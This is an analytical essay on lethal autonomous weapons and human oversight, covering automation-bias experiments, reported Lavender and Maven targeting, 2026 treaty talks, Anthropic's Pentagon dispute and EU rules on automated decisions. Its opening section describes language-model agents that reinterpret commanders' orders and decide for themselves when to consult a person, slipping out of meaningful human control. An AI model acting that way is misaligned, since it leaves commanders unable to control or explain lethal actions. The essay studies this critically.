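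Davidovic is mainly concerned with agents built on language models that gather and combine intelligence before a strike. She thinks human involvement can reduce the safety risks of target-recognition software in a one-way munition, so her argument doesn't condemn the weapon in the desert. An agent is harder to control because it works out for itself how to carry out an order. If a commander tells it to maintain air superiority over a sector, it sets smaller goals, such as watching the area and identifying threats, and reprioritises them when a new radar track appears. It may remember that tree shade changed how a vehicle's colour looked last time, and proceed with less certainty this time. It can also decide when to consult a person, and even if programmers have written a rule for this, the language model interprets the rule.

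Critics could reply that people exercised their judgement earlier, when they designed and tested the agent. Davidovic agrees that a human need not decide at every step, and that diplomats increasingly accept judgement exercised before deployment. But she argues that once the agent has reinterpreted its orders several times, neither the developers' intentions nor the commander's can explain the outcome. Real-time supervision would not help much either, because no person could follow so many decisions. Another AI system would have to supervise the agent, and people would then judge whether that system worked properly rather than whether to attack.

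Davidovic answers the natural objection that a military officer still approves the strike by comparing that officer to a prosecutor. Suppose a police officer tells a prosecutor that a suspect was near the scene and owns the right kind of gun, but leaves out a video that proves he was elsewhere. The prosecutor charges an innocent man. She signed the papers, but the main explanation for the mistake is what the police officer chose to leave out. A military officer who approves a target based on evidence that an AI agent selected is in the same position as the prosecutor.

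The comparison is a good one, but it doesn't fully support Davidovic's argument. Commanders have always relied on intelligence that other people selected. When an agent selects it instead, the explanation may not lead back to any human judgement about the evidence. That matters a great deal for the arguments from judgement and responsibility, but less for the argument from safety, since an agent might leave out fewer important facts than a tired analyst would. Her case also rests on how such agents work in general, and she acknowledges that it is unclear how much armies have used them this way. Good records of what an agent searched for and discarded might restore part of the explanation, but only if someone had time to read them before the strike.

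Davidovic considers banning these agents from the work but thinks a ban is unrealistic. She would rather governments stopped relying on human judgement where it cannot have any effect, since a nominal sign-off is "window dressing" that distracts them from other precautions. She recommends more realistic testing, safeguards that are not open to interpretation by a language model, and limits on how far removed a human judgement may be from its result. She says those limits should depend on the purpose of the judgement. The judgement of a team that tested the weapon last month may be good enough if the purpose is safety. But if the purpose is to respect the person who dies, a judgement that someone made before knowing he was there cannot count, however careful it was.

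## Whether human supervisors really exercise control

A judgement made before launch can't be about a particular person, so governments often promise that someone will review each case as it comes up. But a supervisor can review a recommendation without deciding anything, as when an officer approves every name that software suggests.

### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor needs time, and she also needs information that doesn't come from the machine. Wood and Rebera imagine security software that wrongly flags an unarmed man as a threat. The person on duty looks at the video, sees no weapon and leaves him alone. If the screen had shown only the word "threat" and a score, she would have had no reason to disagree.

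Supervisors may not know where their information came from. A former senior official told Ynetnews, an Israeli news site, that intelligence reports to commanders often didn't make clear whether people or AI had supplied the data. A commander might then read three reports that agree without realising that the same software had supplied the data for all three.

A supervisor must also be able to do the task herself, which becomes harder the longer a machine does it for her. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites evidence that automating part of a job can make the rest more difficult and cause people's skills to decline.

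Finally, she needs the authority to refuse without being punished. Wavell Room (2025), a British military website, describes junior staff who leave inconvenient facts out of a briefing because they fear seeming negative or obstructive. An officer might have the same fear about rejecting her tenth target of the night, especially if she has to explain refusals in writing but not approvals.

### Experiments on automation bias

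Automation bias leads people to accept bad advice from a machine. They can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine. The crew of the USS Vincennes may have done this when they disregarded their own ship's data about the Iranian airliner.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify ten aircraft as their own side's or the enemy's, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most answers, the researchers gave participants advice, which they said came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

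People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with a moderate amount and fell to 16% among those with the most. Moderate familiarity seems to make people rely on AI more. Changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, though, since the advice was sometimes right. Most participants also had little skill at the task. In five practice rounds with no time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing.

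*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Easy rounds with AI advice in which people switched to a wrong answer | 9.0% | 3.9% |
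| Estimated chance of switching when the AI advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The estimates in the last row adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI, so the cadets' greater skill at recognising aircraft doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. Military training might explain the rest. But the cadets took part three years after the public did, fewer than half of those invited completed the survey, and the army had selected them before training them.

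Kahn and her co-authors also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. This probably exaggerates people's distrust. If 702 people play five easy rounds each and get AI advice in 45% of them, that makes about 1,580 rounds, close to the researchers' count of 1,592. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which someone had already given the right answer and the AI agreed, and keeping that answer doesn't show distrust.

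Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers said that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, although the "tested" advisers were no more likely to be right. Trusting an adviser more on this basis would be sensible if the description were accurate, but a manufacturer's claims could mislead a real officer in the same way.

More accurate machines can also make supervision worse, perhaps because people who rarely see a mistake stop looking for one. In a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues quote, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made more automation bias errors when a system was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

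### Supervision in public offices

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, a rule that an office can satisfy by having someone sign the result. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. The other seven require "meaningful" human involvement but don't define it precisely.

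He argues that most of the research gives little reason to trust any of these approaches. London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong. American judges, by contrast, often override software that recommends releasing a defendant. Several studies also found that judges treated black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

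Supervision sometimes works. Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of the errors made by a program that helps them decide which families to investigate. His evidence also mostly predates language models, which can give fluent reasons for their recommendations. Those reasons might help a supervisor find a mistake or persuade her that there isn't one.

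### What is known about Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that Israel's army had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024), an extract in Longreads, cites a source who said that officers often acted only as a "rubber stamp" and that he normally spent about "20 seconds" checking that each target was male before authorising a bombing. Common Dreams quotes a source called B., who said that a person had to verify the target "for just a few seconds".

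Lavender reportedly made errors in about 10% of cases, according to a copy of the investigation in the AI Incident Database. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each name could review 1,000 names in under six hours, but checking that the targets were male would not identify any man Lavender had marked by mistake.

The Israel Defence Forces (IDF) denied the main claims. In a statement published by The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. In a later statement, the IDF (2024) objected that the media reports relied on unidentified sources.

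These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the army's statement about analysts concerns its directives, which officers may ignore, while Abraham's sources described what officers did. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders can't fully assess the claims unless the army gives them access to its systems. Kahn and her co-authors, citing the Washington Post, think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. The 20-second figure is therefore best treated as one anonymous officer's account of his own practice, not a measured average.

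Even if the officer was right, people still made important decisions. They can have real control over policy even when they control each attack in name only. Ynetnews, relaying interviews in the Guardian, reports that the army approved extensive use of Lavender after checking a random sample and concluding that it was 90% accurate. An intelligence officer said that his superiors were always pressing for more targets. Sir David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024) that if things were going wrong, people had set the wrong rules. +972 Magazine, which published Abraham's investigation, ran a follow-up, *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, quoting experts who also blamed human decisions for the killing.

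### The war with Iran

Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that the American military was relying on AI to speed up its operations against Iran. According to Kahn and her co-authors, who cite that report, US Central Command extensively used the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to help identify targets. Information that used to take hours or days reached senior commanders in minutes, and American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short period.

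Before the war, an American army corps using Maven had needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the invasion of Iraq. The army could use the time saved to study each target more carefully or to attack more of them. Figures on speed and staffing don't show which happened in Iran, or how long anyone spent checking a target. It would be wrong to assume that officers there reviewed targets as quickly as Abraham's source said he did in Gaza.

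### Moral cover and scapegoats

Requiring supervision can do harm if the supervision is nominal. Green argues that such a requirement makes faulty software seem acceptable and lets agencies and manufacturers shift the blame to low-ranking staff. For example, the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin both allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing, reasoning that judges could decide how much weight to give them. The Wisconsin court acknowledged that the program, COMPAS, was imperfect. If judges simply followed the scores, this justification would no longer hold, but the ruling would still allow their use.

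The same signature can later make an officer a scapegoat, as can a law that names her without giving her real power. Her superiors can blame her for not checking a target even if they set a pace at which nobody could have checked it properly.

### What would follow if supervision fails

Anyone who argues that armies and courts should drop human supervision because it adds so little would need to show more than that supervisors nearly always agree with the machine. An attentive supervisor of an excellent machine would do the same. The value of supervision depends on whether supervisors reject the machine's wrong recommendations more often than its right ones, and on how much harm comes from accepting a wrong recommendation or rejecting a right one.

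Suppose an army's targeting system names 1,000 people, 900 of them correctly. A supervisor rejects 40 of the 100 wrong names, but also 90 of the 900 right ones. That makes 850 correct decisions (810 names rightly approved and 40 rightly rejected), compared with the machine's 900. Her review lowers accuracy, but it also spares 40 people who should never have been on the list, and the army can reconsider the 90 names she wrongly rejected. In a bail court, the extra mistakes might instead be people whom a judge jailed against the software's advice, and the case for removing the judge from the decision would then be much stronger.

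Anyone who defends removing the human supervisor must also show that better working conditions wouldn't make the supervisor more useful, and that the supervisor is there only to improve accuracy. Someone who thinks the person targeted is owed a human decision will say that nominal supervision doesn't provide one, but removing the supervisor wouldn't provide one either.

Supporters of a ban draw the opposite conclusion, that nobody should use a system that people can't supervise. This also assumes that using it unsupervised would be wrong, which evidence about automation bias can't establish. They could support that assumption with the arguments about judgement and dignity, or with proof that the unsupervised machine makes too many mistakes. They also have to show that supervision would fail in the use they want to ban. Failures by hurried officers in one war are some evidence of this, but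 they don't prove that an officer with an hour to study one target would do no better.

People also defer to other people. In the nine-country experiment, participants changed their answers most often when the advice came from a human analyst whom the researchers described as extensively trained. If nominal review makes it wrong to use a target list that software produced, it is also wrong to use one that analysts produced and a tired commander signed. The best reply is that software can produce names much faster, so equally careless review can lead to many more deaths.

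Davidovic's argument against using some AI agents in lethal operations likewise depends on the premise that human judgement is necessary there. Green opposes both banning all government algorithms and letting them run unsupervised. He says an agency should have to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and get public approval before adopting it.

### Making supervision work

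Slowing the work down is the most direct remedy. At ten minutes a name, one officer would need about 167 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work, to review 1,000 names. A limit of six targets per officer per hour would guarantee an average of ten minutes for each target, and inspectors could check compliance from the records. It would also make it harder for superiors to demand more targets than officers can examine. But the limit would be unworkable for defense against incoming missiles, and an officer with ten minutes but no independent information might just spend longer looking at the same score.

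The aircraft experiment offers only indirect support for slowing down. Participants changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time. But those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so we can't tell how much the shorter time mattered.

Another proposal is for supervisors to record their own view, with reasons, before they see the machine's. Horowitz and Kahn had everyone answer before seeing the advice, so they couldn't test whether this order helps. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested it in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right, so the procedure didn't clearly make them better at spotting its mistakes.

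It is also hard to apply to software that searches a whole population, because the officer has no opinion about a man until the software produces his name. She could instead examine his file without the score, mixed with the files of people the software had not flagged. If she can't tell which files belong to fighters, she has no independent basis for approving an attack.

The West Point results give some support for training, but a short course could backfire if a little knowledge of AI makes people rely on it more. Experience in the task helps, though not enough. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with what they said were an AI's assessments. When the supposed AI was correct, the least and most experienced radiologists both gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most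 experienced about 45%.

None of this helps an officer who is afraid to refuse. A commander could protect her by requiring reasons for approvals as well as refusals, and by not judging her performance by how many targets she approves. He could also add files he knows are wrong to her queue, with safeguards so that no one acts on them, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to test their screeners. If she approves most of these files, he should stop the strikes that depend on her review until he finds out whether she lacked time, information, skill or the confidence to say no.

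## Which bans and limits the arguments support

A commander who halts strikes until his officers can catch planted mistakes has imposed a small moratorium. It should end once they can, because their poor performance was his only reason for it. Treaties and statutes can stay in force for decades, so the people who write them need to know which of their reasons will last that long.

### Fitting the rule to the reason

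A permanent ban needs a reason that would still apply if machines improved. The arguments from judgement, right reasons and dignity provide one, because they imply that a machine should not decide to kill a person, however well it decides. They support a ban on machines making that decision, but not on guns that shoot down missiles or software that can only block a soldier's unlawful shot.

Several defenders of these arguments admit that saving enough lives could outweigh the wrong of killing by machine. Their principle is then a presumption against such killing, but a law can be stricter than the moral principle behind it. The UN convention against torture, for example, allows no exceptions, even in war. Someone who thinks torture might be justified in some imaginable case can still support that rule, because officials who could claim an exception would claim it far too often. The same reasoning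 could support an absolute ban on killing by machine, but it depends on how generals would use an exception.

Objections about errors, bias or hurried supervision support moratoria, tests and limits suited to the particular fault. If a weapon mistakes farmers for fighters, an army can keep it away from farmland. If civilians may wander into the area, the army can shorten the weapon's flight. The danger that criminal gangs could get a weapon calls for controls on production and export, because testing can't prevent it. The responsibility gap calls for records, compensation and officers with real powers.

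The lives-saved argument supports permitting autonomous weapons that meet a performance standard. An army could use one for a particular task once independent tests had shown that it wrongly attacked fewer people than trained soldiers with the best available equipment. No one has published evidence from combat that would meet this standard, so a government that took Arkin's argument seriously would not yet let machines hunt people in towns. For now, the standard would have much the same effect as a moratorium. People who disagree completely about whether machines may kill could therefore vote for the same law today, and would disagree about it only once a weapon passed the tests.

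### Two tiers

The two-tier approach is meant to address both kinds of objection by prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

The Red Cross draws a similar line. Its August working paper (ICRC, 2026) recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly". The words "or used" would cover a munition built to target tanks that an officer resets to target infantry. The Red Cross would also prohibit unpredictable weapons. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, contrasts these with a bullet, whose path is easy to predict.

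The working paper would let the remaining autonomous weapons attack only "military objectives by nature". The law of war allows an army to attack an object because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank is military by nature, whereas a school can become a lawful target through its use, such as while soldiers are firing from its windows. Somebody has to notice when the soldiers start firing and when they leave, which is presumably why the Red Cross would leave such targets to human judgment.

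| Weapon | Under the Red Cross proposal | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles | Permitted with limits | A missile is military by nature |
| Munition that hunts radars in an empty desert | Permitted with limits | An air-defence radar is military by nature |
| Drone that hunts tanks | Permitted with limits | It targets the tank, although the crew will probably die |
| Drone that hunts civilian lorries carrying ammunition | Forbidden | The lorries are military only because of their use |
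| Munition that attacks armed people in a town | Forbidden | It targets people |

The first three rows assume that users can predict what the weapon will do. Since 2021 the Red Cross has also asked for limits on how long, over what area and on what scale such weapons operate, and for supervisors who can intervene in time.

The reason for banning unpredictable weapons could disappear, because engineers might make a weapon more predictable. The ban on targeting people could rest on a technical limit of this kind or on a moral objection that better technology wouldn't remove. If the problem is that machines can't recognise a surrender, the ban should lapse when they can, but it should stay if the problem is that no human decided to kill that particular person. Governments that adopted the ban without settling which reason it rests on would leave their successors to argue about whether it should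 lapse.

The distinction between people and objects doesn't quite fit the moral arguments either. A tank's crew are people, and nobody has considered them individually when an autonomous drone attacks their tank. The distinction makes more sense as a compromise, because tanks are easier to recognise than fighters and civilians rarely drive them. Armies would also lose much less by giving up autonomous attacks on infantry than by giving up all autonomous weapons.

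### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The Group of Governmental Experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, its chair said the agreed elements include a definition, the application of humanitarian law, human control and judgement, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. They also require that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. France's delegate said the report confirmed the two-tier approach.

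The first tier adds little to existing law. Human Rights Watch describes it as restricting systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law, which no army could lawfully use anyway. Neither the chair nor Human Rights Watch mentioned a ban on targeting people when they described the final text. In its December 2025 draft, the CCW GGE (2026) proposed that states not make, acquire or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully, except the few needed for training and countermeasures. Human Rights Watch reports that the final text drops the references to design and development, which probably weakens that part.

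The elements therefore rest almost entirely on contingent objections, but they answer even those weakly. Human Rights Watch says that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and that the final version omits predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Anyone who wants a performance standard should regret this as much as supporters of a ban do. An army can't show that a weapon is safer than soldiers without measuring its reliability, and investigators can't hold anyone responsible for an attack they can't trace.

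France also listed questions that the experts had left open, including when an army must review a modified weapon again, how far a weapon may change the parameters of its own mission, and how accountability would work in practice. The drone that learned to bomb people who were sitting still raises these questions.

The definition is very broad, because it includes technological components "operating together" with a weapon. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that a sensor in a military network might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could supply one with data. Governments might then have to give the sensor the same legal review as a weapon. Such a broad definition would be alarming in a treaty that banned everything it defined, but it is less of a problem in a two-tier treaty, where most of the systems covered would only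 have to meet certain conditions.

### The vote in New York and the compromise in Geneva

In October 2026, 163 states in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, backed a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). The vote couldn't oblige any state to negotiate. The negotiations would take place in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

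The CCW's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding treaty. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. According to Yeni Şafak, the conference's president said some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate".

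Early on 21 November the conference settled on a two-year mandate to "elaborate" an instrument. Anews reports that the experts may recommend making it a binding protocol, but nobody has promised that it will become one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions seem fair, since governments have agreed to write an instrument but have not agreed to be bound by it.

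The United States has mostly argued for more time and flexibility. Its delegate told the September preparatory meeting that the experts still had to work out how existing law applies to these weapons, and suggested that states voluntarily share information about their practice. At the previous Review Conference, in 2021, the US delegation said a non-binding text would help clarify what the law requires and encourage responsible behaviour, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*.

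Russia's delegate used a version of the lives-saved argument, saying that autonomous weapons had big advantages and could significantly reduce the harm that humanitarian law is meant to limit. He offered no evidence. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Russia's part in weakening the text, because a government that expected its weapons to prove safer than soldiers would have little reason to worry about the word "reliability".

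India asked the other states not to stigmatise new technology or obstruct legitimate research, and said that countries face different threats. At an earlier meeting, according to another United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the experts' work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

Supporters of a treaty relied heavily on the arguments that the rules needed to be clear and that governments needed to act soon. Austria's delegate said that without common rules there would be "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", which could undermine the law. Human Rights Watch and its partners wanted governments to act before the weapons became entrenched in military practice. Switzerland said it would accept both binding and non-binding parts. That might be a workable compromise, for instance with a binding ban on targeting people and non-binding guidance on testing everything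 else.

### Whether a ban would work

Opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons often say that nobody could verify it. Inspectors can count missiles in a silo, but a software update could quickly make a remotely piloted drone autonomous, and the wreckage would look the same either way.

Governments have banned weapons without being able to inspect for them. A 1995 protocol to the CCW bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It has no inspectors, yet no army seems to have blinded enemy soldiers with such weapons on any scale since. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines relies mainly on governments' own reports, and its members have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. Many governments, manufacturers and officers obey a ban because it is the law, even when nobody is likely to catch them.

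The comparison has limits, because a mine in a field is evidence that somebody laid it, and a ward full of blinded soldiers would be hard to explain away. An autonomous attack leaves no such trace unless the army keeps records of who chose the target. A treaty could require those records and let investigators see them after suspicious deaths. A determined government could falsify them, but it would need help from people who knew the truth. This is another reason to regret that traceability was dropped from the September text.

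A more serious worry is that rivals will ignore the ban. The history of landmines supports both sides. In 1996 the members of the CCW could agree only on tighter limits, so Canada and other willing governments wrote a separate treaty that banned anti-personnel mines completely. More than 160 states eventually joined. The United States, Russia and China did not, but trade in the mines nearly stopped. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosives left behind by war fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, but had risen to around 6,000 in 2024. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided that they might need mines, and all five had left the treaty by the end of February 2026.

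Stern reports that in 2021 a campaigner suggested taking the same route with autonomous weapons, so that willing states could agree first and then put pressure on the others. South Africa, which wants a treaty, warned in September against moving the talks out of the CCW, because splitting them between several forums could deepen divisions. South Korea also wanted to keep the talks there, and stressed the need to involve all the major states. A treaty without the major military powers could still stigmatise the weapons and keep them out of many arsenals. But the five withdrawals suggest that such a ban is weakest among members who feel threatened, and those are the members most likely to have a use for the weapons.

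The ban on blinding lasers is a more encouraging precedent, since the United States, Russia and China all accepted it. But they gave up little, because an army that can aim a laser at a soldier's eyes can usually shoot him instead. Autonomous weapons are much more useful, particularly when the enemy jams radio links, so the landmine treaty is probably the better guide.

Under the two-tier approach, a country gives up less by keeping the rules when an enemy breaks them. The small country whose pilots have lost contact with their drones could still send drones to search for the invader's tanks, but it could not send them after soldiers on foot. Losing that option would be a real sacrifice, though a much smaller one than giving up autonomous weapons altogether.

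How much a rival's cheating matters also depends on the reason for the rule. If the reason is that killing a person by machine violates his dignity, it is still wrong when the enemy does it first, just as one army's torture of prisoners does not entitle the other to torture. Supporters who make this argument want the major powers to join a ban, but their case doesn't depend on it. If the reason is that autonomous weapons let crises escalate too quickly, a ban that only one side obeys achieves much less, so supporters need the major powers to join.

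Finally, opponents say that existing law is enough because it already forbids attacks on civilians and indiscriminate weapons. It also forbade them before 1995, when governments adopted the protocol on blinding lasers. Governments disagreed about whether blinding a soldier caused "unnecessary suffering", which the law had long prohibited, and the protocol settled what they could do without settling that argument. It still allowed rangefinders and other military lasers, which is a fair answer to India's worry about research. The American delegate's request for more time to explain how existing law applies is some evidence that the law is unclear. Still, a government can clarify a law without adding to it, and good guidelines might be enough to meet most contingent objections. They would not satisfy anyone with an intrinsic objection, because existing law has detailed rules about whom an army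 may attack but does not plainly require that a person decide.

### When a company refuses

A supplier can also restrict how an army uses its software. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models, tried to do this with the Pentagon. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* gives the company's account. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025, and that September it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

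The Pentagon rejected any limits set by a private contractor, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and so stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

Anthropic says it objects to autonomous weapons because today's models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions safely, TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports. That reason supports only a moratorium, which the company could end if it came to trust a later model. Its refusal also left much military work open. The Week, citing the Washington Post, reports that the Pentagon was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran that March.

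The Pentagon replied that private companies should not dictate how the military operates. This argument has some force in a democracy, where voters can remove a government but not a company's directors. But refusing work does not give a supplier control of the army, which can buy from someone else. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns it "could just stop using Claude". A supplier may surely refuse a use it thinks is unsafe, just as an engineer may refuse to certify a bridge she thinks will collapse under a lorry, even if the government wants to drive the lorry across.

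The courts have so far split. Lin blocked the Pentagon temporarily in March and ruled against it on 27 August. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that her order let the department choose another supplier but not punish Anthropic for refusing. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. According to *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (Associated Press, 2026), the majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law concerns what a supplier does, not its reasons. It also held that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing authorised work.

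Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, given how it had treated similar rulings since 2018.

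A company's refusal is a weak limit, because competitors may accept the contract and the company may change its policy under new owners or financial pressure. The refusal can still be useful evidence, since a manufacturer gives up money by saying its own product is too unreliable to kill people.

### Courts and public offices

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on her. The right has exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent and for cases where a law authorises the decision and protects her interests. Under the first two exceptions, she can still put her side of the case, contest the result and demand that a person intervene. The rule mainly reflects the most defensible form of the dignity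 argument, which is that nobody should face a serious decision with no one to appeal to.

Organisations can exploit the word "solely" by adding the nominal supervision that Green criticised. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a program that officially only advises a benefits office might count as making the decisions if the staff nearly always follow it.

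The EU's AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they help judges research the facts and the law or apply the law to a case, or if public authorities use them to assess claims for benefits. Their makers must manage risks, check the data, keep records and achieve suitable accuracy. They must also design the systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on them too much, and override or stop them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for these systems.

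The high-risk rules reflect contingent objections, because a court may use any system that meets the rules. The Act's introduction says that software should not replace judges and that the final decision must remain human. This resembles the argument from judgement, but introductory passages in EU laws guide interpretation and don't create duties of their own. The Act goes further on policing, where since February 2025 it has banned the use of AI to assess someone's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. This ban reflects the demand for individual justice, that the state should judge a person by what she has done rather than by what people like her tend to do. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

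France has had a stricter rule for courts since 1978. No judicial decision that involves assessing a person's behaviour may be based on automated processing of personal data intended to evaluate aspects of his personality. The original law let public offices use such processing as long as it was not the sole basis for a decision. The legislators left the word "sole" out of the rule for judges, so a French judge who based a sentence on a score like the one from COMPAS would apparently break the law even if she made the final decision herself. The rule has no exception for accurate software. It puts an intrinsic objection into law, and its justification has not had to change as computers have improved.

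The High Court of Kerala, in India, adopted a similarly firm policy for its district courts in July 2025. Judges may not use AI to reach any finding, order or judgment. They may use approved tools for some other tasks, but they must check the results, and the courts must keep a record of every use. The policy's stated reason is that responsibility for a judgment lies entirely with the judge. The ban makes more sense if judges must also decide cases themselves, because the stated reason alone would allow a judge to adopt a program's answer and take the blame if it was wrong, much as a general could agree to answer for a drone.

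Huq's 2020 article challenges the idea behind all these rules. He examines four possible grounds for a right to a human decision. People might be more accurate than machines across the whole population. Individuals might be owed a chance to take part and to hear reasons. Machine decisions might be too poorly reasoned or show too little concern for the individual. They might also harm other people. He concludes that none justifies a general right. He proposes instead a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which fits the consistency argument because the test is a decision's accuracy and fairness, whoever or whatever makes it.

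Huq's case against a general right to a human decision is persuasive, since hardly anyone needs a person to calculate a parking fine. But it doesn't rule out a narrower right. A defendant facing prison has a strong claim to be heard by someone who can be persuaded, and a claimant whose excuse the rules don't cover needs someone who can make an exception. A legislature could limit the right to cases like these and apply Huq's standard to the rest.

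A law could let software decide in a person's favour but not against them. Since January 2025, California has let health insurers use AI in reviewing claims, but only a doctor or another qualified professional may refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. A benefits office could follow the same rule, with software approving straightforward claims and an official deciding every refusal. Most claimants would get their money sooner, and nobody would be refused without a person considering their case. The rule would not remove bias, because software might send one group's claims to officials more often than another's. It would also achieve little if officials had too many refusals to consider each one properly.
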